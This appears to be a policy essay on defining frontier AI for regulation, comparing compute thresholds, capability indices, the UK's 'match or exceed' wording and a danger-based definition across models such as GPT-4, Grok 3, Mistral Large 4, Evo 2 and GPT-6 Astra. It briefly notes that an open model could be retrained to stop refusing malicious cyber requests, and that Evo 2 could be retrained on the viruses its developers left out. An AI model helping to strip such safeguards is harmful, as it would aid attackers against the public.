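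Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model's rating determines when the company must have adequate safeguards. It needs them before releasing a model rated High, and during development as well for a model rated Critical, even if it never plans to release that model. This makes sense because an attacker could steal an unreleased model, or the model could cause damage during testing.

OpenAI is open to the same criticism as the NSA, that it both sets and applies its own standard. It also has a commercial reason to avoid a rating that may delay a product, although it gave Astra the higher rating. But because OpenAI has published the wording of its standard, outsiders can argue about whether the rating was right, which they cannot do with the NSA's threshold.

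### Putting a number on "match"

The UK's phrase "match or exceed" requires a relative test, but neither it nor "state-of-the-art" in the White House framework specifies a margin. An index such as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which puts models' results on many different tests onto a single scale, could supply one. GPT-6 Astra had the top score, 167, in September 2026.

Suppose a law counted every general-purpose model within 10 points of the leader as frontier AI, though nobody has proposed such a rule. In September 2026 the cut-off would have been 157. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the top score was rising by about 15 points a year, and its later estimate was 14. At 15 points a year, a model that was the best in the world at release would drop out of the group after about eight months.

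| Margin behind the leader | Cut-off in September 2026 | How long a former leader stays in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 162 | About 4 months |
| 10 points | 157 | 8 to 9 months |
| 15 points | 152 | 12 to 13 months |
| 20 points | 147 | 16 to 17 months |

GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. By September 2026 it was 17 points behind Astra and would have qualified only under the widest of these margins. A margin of about 15 points is roughly equivalent to the 12 months in the Frontier Model Forum's membership test.

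The eight-month figure holds only while progress stays at the same speed. Epoch AI found that the top score had grown about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year. At that rate, the same 10-point margin would have kept a former leader in the group for about 15 months. A legislature would therefore have to decide whether the gap in ability or the gap in time mattered more.

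As with a relative compute threshold, one release could move the cut-off abruptly. If growth continued at the recent rate, the top score in March 2027 would be about 174 and the cut-off about 164. A company expecting its next model to score 166 would therefore prepare to follow the rules. But if a rival unexpectedly released a model that scored 180, the cut-off would rise to 170 and the rules would not cover the company's model.

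Small revisions to the index could matter too. One edition gives OpenAI's reasoning model o1 a score of 142.3 and another gives it 142.7. That difference is trivial for research, but under a legal cut-off of 142.5 it would have changed o1's status even though the model was the same.

A single score also doesn't show what a model is good at, so a model that was excellent at cyberattacks but mediocre at everything else might fall far below the cut-off. An index of cyber ability would solve that problem, but a dangerous model would still fall below the cut-off once enough better models had appeared.

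### Why a score can mislead

A developer can test unfinished versions of a model, but the final result comes only after training, too late to help the company decide whether to protect the weights from the start. OpenAI's rule that a Critical model needs safeguards during development depends on the company noticing the danger early enough.

A low score can also reflect weak testing. Breaking into a protected system shows that a model has the ability, but a failed attempt may mean only that the tester gave poor instructions, allowed too little time or left out a useful tool. OpenAI recognised this when it released GPT-5.6 Sol, judging that the model did not cross the company's risk threshold but acknowledging that there could be unforeseen risks if someone combined it with other tools. For the same reason, it was sensible to report in August that Astra might be Critical instead of waiting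 for proof.

The software around a model can greatly change its test score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard *harness*, the program that presents the puzzles and passes the model's moves back. It scored 99.9% with another harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view as it works.

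The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models, because the standard harness does not favour any company. That is the right choice for a relative test. A rival that scored 70% with the standard harness would be ahead of Astra on equal terms, but would look far behind if a regulator compared that score with Astra's 99.9%.

For an absolute test of danger, a model's score with the best available tools is more relevant than its score with ordinary ones. An attacker will use whatever tools work best and has no need for a fair comparison between models. If a law set its threshold at 80% on some test of hacking, and a model scored 63% with ordinary tools but nearly 100% with better ones, the regulator should treat it as above the threshold. However, someone may publish better tools after the test, so a model that was below the threshold in January could be above it in June without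 any further training.

In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) warns that rules for models will not cover products that let a model operate a computer, such as OpenAI Codex and Claude Cowork, although these products pose risks of their own. The model inside such a product is sometimes not a frontier one.

Good tests also quickly become too easy. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was about 0.5%. Six months later, the top score on one version of the test was close to the maximum. Once several models score near 100%, the test no longer shows how they compare, so a regulator using a relative test needs a steady supply of harder ones. This is less of a problem for an absolute test. A driving test remains useful even if nearly everyone passes, as long as it still tests the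 right skills.

### The case for a definition that officials update

Two American think tanks argued in 2026 that the law should define frontier models by capability and let officials update the definition. In its August commentary, the Center for Data Innovation recommended that Congress have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) consult companies and then develop and update a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks the law was meant to reduce.

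The think tank's main reason was that, in its view, fixed compute thresholds miss some risky models and burden the developers of harmless ones. It also wanted to stop legal definitions from diverging further.

Sexton had made a similar case in May, but was less critical of compute, which he called "a workable proxy" for now. He wanted the federal government to have the power to define the relevant capabilities because companies release the same models across state and national borders. He thought the states should keep their rules as similar as possible until Congress acted.

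Both proposals leave unclear whether the capability test should be absolute or relative. The Center for Data Innovation wants the category to cover abilities that could lead to catastrophe, which suggests an absolute test. It also wants the category to stay relatively small, which is easier with a relative test. These aims conflict once dangerous abilities spread to many cheap models. Officials could keep the category small by raising the threshold, but that would exclude models that were as dangerous as before.

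Sexton defines frontier models as the most advanced of their time, but wants policy to cover "the most concerning model capabilities", which older models may also have. His list of seven frontier models includes GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. Each comes from a different company, so the list looks more like a selection of each company's best model than a ranking by ability. A regulator would need to explain why a company's second-best model was missing if it outperformed another company's best.

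The proposals also depend on a capable and trusted body to do the measuring. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI, which had recently changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Former officials told the AP that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this could politicise the results, while others thought it might bring the centre more influence and money.

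None of this makes a capability definition wrong in principle. Congress could give the centre more staff and protect its independence, and OpenAI itself had called for the centre to get more money and support. But under a capability definition, whoever chooses the tests, the harness and the pass mark largely decides which companies the law covers. They would have to resist pressure from companies that wanted to escape the rules and from politicians who wanted to help or punish those companies.

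Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that compute is much easier to verify than capability. Competent auditors with the same records of chips and running time should reach similar totals, but competent testers may get very different results from the same model, as ARC-AGI-3 showed. This argument is strong if the main aim is to tell companies in advance whether they have duties, but weaker if it is to find every dangerous model.

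The Frontier Model Forum, like Heim and Koessler, thinks compute is at best an initial filter for deciding which models to examine more closely. Such a filter would save a small agency from testing thousands of ordinary models, but officials would still need a power like the European Commission's to select dangerous models below the compute threshold.

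## The same models under each definition

A model can be frontier AI under one definition and not under another, even when everyone agrees on what it can do and how its developer trained it. The table applies five tests to six models, one of them at two dates. The UK's wording for Bletchley Park appears twice, first measured against the leading models of October 2023 (the fixed reading) and then against the leading models of the day (the moving reading). Anderljung and colleagues proposed the danger definition, which covers highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to the public. The last two columns are the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

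The answers are for late 2026 unless the row gives another date. They show only whether the model meets the definition, and the developer of a model that does may still have no duties. The distilled model is hypothetical. Its developer used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train it on the outputs of a leading model of late 2026, and it scores slightly below that model.

| Model | UK wording, fixed reading | UK wording, moving reading | Danger definition | EU presumption (10^25) | US state laws (10^26) |
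|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, October 2023 | Yes: one of the leaders | Yes: one of the leaders | No: the definition's authors thought no public model dangerous enough | Yes: about 2.1 × 10^25 | No: about a fifth of the threshold |
| GPT-4, late 2026 | Yes: it still matches the leaders of 2023 | No: far behind | No: its abilities are the same | Yes: its compute is the same | No: its compute is the same |
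| Grok 3 | Yes: more capable than GPT-4 | No: newer models have overtaken it | Unknown: its size does not show what harm it could do | Yes: about 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes: over four times the threshold |
| Mistral Large 4 | Yes: more capable than GPT-4 | No: at least five open models score higher | Unknown: it might help attackers, but nobody knows how much | Unknown: no published figure | Unknown, probably no: it would need a very long training run |
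| Small distilled model | Yes: more capable than GPT-4 | Unknown: "match" has no stated margin | Unknown: it depends on which abilities it kept | No: half the threshold | No: a twentieth of the threshold |
| Evo 2 | No: it works only with genetic sequences | No: it works only with genetic sequences | Unknown: it may not be a foundation model in the relevant sense | No: about 2.2 × 10^24 | No: about a fiftieth of the threshold |
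| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Yes: more capable than GPT-4 | Yes: ahead of released models | Yes: OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability | Unknown, very probably yes: no published figure | Unknown: no published figure |

### GPT-4 and Grok 3

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI estimates it at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP from the hardware and the length of the training run, and rates the estimate as low-precision. The true figure would have to be less than half the estimate to fall below the EU's threshold, and nearly five times the estimate to exceed the one in US state law. It is therefore more certain that GPT-4 falls outside the US state-law definition than that it falls within the EU's.

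Under the UK's wording, GPT-4 still counts as frontier AI in late 2026 if the standard is fixed at the most advanced models of 2023, but not if the standard rises as models improve. OpenAI's o1, a later and stronger model than GPT-4, scored about 25 points below Astra on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and GPT-4 is even further behind.

The EU AI Act still presumes that GPT-4 matches the most advanced models, though GPT-4 no longer does. The Center for Data Innovation reads the Act as one that would allow OpenAI to rebut the presumption by showing this. The presumption had no effect in October 2023 because the Act was not yet law.

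The "no" under the danger definition is not certain, because the definition covers what a model *could* do. The UK government thought that better software could help agents correct their own mistakes, so an agent built around GPT-4 today might do things that AutoGPT could not do in 2023. It still seems unlikely that this would make GPT-4 severely dangerous.

Grok 3 is well above both compute thresholds. The database *Compute-intensive models* puts its training compute at 4.64 × 10^26 FLOP, based on the training time for a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and on statements by xAI. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second. Even at 40% of that speed, the cluster would pass 10^26 operations in about a month.

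xAI itself has since replaced the model. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run by July 2026 was for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Under California's definition Grok 3 remains a frontier model however old it gets, but xAI did not have to publish the report that SB 53 requires at release, because it had released Grok 3 almost a year before the law took effect. The company still counts as a frontier developer for having trained it.

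Grok 3 also meets the compute threshold that Anderljung and colleagues suggested as a first check for danger. Under their proposal, a risk assessment would then have determined whether it stayed in the category. An outsider who knows only the compute cannot carry out that assessment.

### Mistral Large 4

The French company Mistral offered its largest model as a preview on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that the model scored 38 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At least five Chinese open models scored higher, and the best of them scored 46.

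That is enough for Large 4 to count as frontier AI on the fixed reading. Agents built on 2023 models often got stuck in loops, while Large 4 solved 18 of 19 security challenges within 40 minutes, according to figures from Mistral that Gerke reports in *Large 4*.

The "no" under the moving reading depends on comparing models by an overall score. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* calls Large 4 a "modèle frontière" (frontier model), while reporting that it trails Astra and two Chinese open models on a coding benchmark. But in the same early results, Large 4 scored three times as high as Astra on a benchmark of legal work and was better at locating objects in satellite images. A law firm might reasonably say that Large 4 exceeds the most advanced models, while a software company might reasonably say that it is far behind them.

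Large 4's best result on the Artificial Analysis tests was for hacking. According to Tom's Hardware, it scored 81.7% on a test of complete cyberattack tasks, which Mistral describes as the highest score of any model. Astra scored 0% on the same test, but it declined some of the tasks, so the result is weak evidence of its ability. On another of Artificial Analysis's cyber tests, Astra scored 37% and Large 4 scored 16%. An official who compared models by the first test alone would treat Astra's refusals as a lack of ability.

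Refusals also matter under the danger definition. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, Mistral claims that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests but admits that it could still make real attacks easier. Anyone can now download the model and try to train it to stop refusing. It is unknown whether the help it could then give an attacker amounts to a severe risk to the public.

Mistral has not published the model's training compute, but the amount of training data needed to reach each threshold can be estimated from the number of active parameters. Even with 52 billion active parameters, the top of the reported range, the model would need about 32 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP and ten times as many to reach 10^26.

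The other estimate is based on the hardware. Gerke reports that Mistral says it trained Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip performs 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second and the cluster averages 40% of full speed, it would reach 10^25 operations in about a month and 10^26 in about ten months. Less precise arithmetic, which many developers use to save time, could halve both periods.

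Both methods suggest that Large 4 is probably below the American threshold, but neither shows whether it is above the EU's. According to news.at, Mistral's documents do not reveal how the company classifies Large 4 under the AI Act. Mistral classifies the previous model, Large 3, as a "General Purpose AI Model" without mentioning systemic risk. Yet Epoch AI had estimated the training compute of an even earlier model, Large 2, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, though with low precision.

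If Large 4 turned out to exceed 10^26 FLOP, Mistral's duties in California would depend on its revenue. It would have only the lighter duties if its revenue was $500 million or less. The three billion euros it raised from investors in September 2026 would not count as revenue.

### The distilled model

A small model can score nearly as high as a large one. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash uses 18 billion parameters for each token, while the larger GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion. Tom's Hardware reports that they score 42 and 45 on the Artificial Analysis index. Whether or not the smaller model was distilled, suppose that the hypothetical student is also three points behind its teacher.

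More precise scores would not show whether it "matches" the teacher, because the UK's wording sets no margin.

The compute thresholds give a clear answer that is hard to defend. GLM-5.3-Flash scored four points higher than Mistral Large 4, yet it would need about 93 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, nearly three times as many as Large 4.

European law partly allows for this. Under the Commission's guidelines, a smaller version made from a larger model still counts as general-purpose AI if the larger one did, according to Technology's Legal Edge, so the basic duties apply to the student. This guidance concerns general-purpose status and does not by itself put the student in the systemic-risk category, although the Commission could designate it. New York's legislature removed its clause on distilled models in March 2026. That clause would not have covered the student anyway, because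 its training would have cost about $3.5 million at the price Heim and Koessler assumed, below the $5 million minimum.

Under the danger definition, the student's average score matters less than which abilities it kept. If its training text was mostly office work, it might write reports as well as its teacher but answer questions about viruses poorly. If the developer had distilled the teacher's hacking skills instead, the student would pose a very different risk despite having a similar average score.

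### Evo 2

Evo 2 is a model of DNA from the Arc Institute, an American research organisation. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports that the model can predict which mutations are harmful, including in the breast-cancer gene BRCA1, and generate new sequences as long as a small genome. The developers published the model's parameters, code and training data.

NVIDIA, which worked with the institute, says the larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. If each letter counts as one token, the usual formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold. Because the developers have published both numbers, the estimate is unlikely to be wrong by enough to put the model above the threshold. Epoch AI searched for biological models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and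 found no disclosed examples.

Evo 2, like AlphaFold, is too narrow to count as frontier AI under either reading of the UK's wording. The Bletchley Declaration might include it as a "relevant" narrow system. Biden's executive order would have required a report on it, because its training compute is about 22 times the order's threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

In Europe, it might not even count as general-purpose. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2025) explains that the Commission's guidelines treat models that work with something other than language as less likely to show generality.

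The danger definition is the hardest to apply, because it requires a foundation model trained on broad data. Evo 2's developers call it a biological foundation model, and its data come from every branch of life but consist only of genetic sequences. Even if that is broad enough, the danger is uncertain. As a safety measure, the developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants, out of the training data. Since the model is open, somebody could try to add them back with further training, but it would take experiments to find out how well that works.

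### Astra before its release

In August 2026 GPT-6 Astra existed but the public could not use it. It was frontier AI under the moving reading, because "match or exceed" has no exception for unreleased models. Outsiders could not confirm this until September, when they saw its scores. It also met the danger definition, because OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level.

OpenAI has published no compute figure for Astra. In 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5, which it roughly estimated at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the prediction and the estimate are both right, Astra is above the EU's threshold. To pass the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, it would need at least 1.6 times GPT-4.5's estimated compute, which is plausible but not certain. Astra is the only model in the table that could meet all five definitions. If it used less than 10^26 FLOP,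 it would not be a frontier model under state law, even though it is the first model that OpenAI rated Critical.

The European Commission may have known more than the public because, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, developers should estimate a model's total compute before a large training run and notify the Commission if it will meet the threshold. But the Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, which Steptoe describes as making them available there for the first time. A company could train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, use it only in its own American offices, and have no duties under these rules.

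California requires a developer to report on an individual model only when it releases the model, so OpenAI did not have to report on Astra in August, regardless of the model's compute.

### Which disagreements better data would settle

The answers for Mistral Large 4 and Astra in the last two columns are unknown because their developers have not published exact training compute figures. If they did, each answer would become "yes" or "no" without any change to the definitions.

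Regulators can sometimes obtain them. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information by the end of that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some went to developers of the most advanced models, though the Commission did not name them. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Outsiders could learn from an entry for Mistral Large 4 how officials had classified it, but not how much compute Mistral had used.

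Thorough testing could resolve only some of the unknowns under the danger definition. It could show how much Grok 3 helps a novice plan an attack, or whether retraining Evo 2 on the missing viruses gives it a dangerous skill. But two people could accept the same results and still disagree about whether the danger was "sufficient", because Anderljung and colleagues never set a threshold.

Nobody disputes that GPT-4 led in 2023 and has since fallen far behind, so no test result would settle whether it is still frontier AI in late 2026. The answer depends on what the definition is for. A government choosing which companies to invite to a summit has little reason to count a model as frontier because it was once the best, but one that required safeguards in 2023 might not want them to lapse just because a competitor released something better.

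More testing might make the disagreement over Mistral Large 4 worse. Each new benchmark could reveal another subject in which it does better or worse than Astra, and someone would still have to decide how much weight to give legal work relative to coding.

The argument over Evo 2 is about whether the range of tasks a model can perform should matter at all. Someone comparing the leading AI companies can leave Evo 2 out because it does not compete with their models. An official trying to prevent an engineered epidemic has good reason to examine it, even though it cannot do general tasks such as writing a letter.
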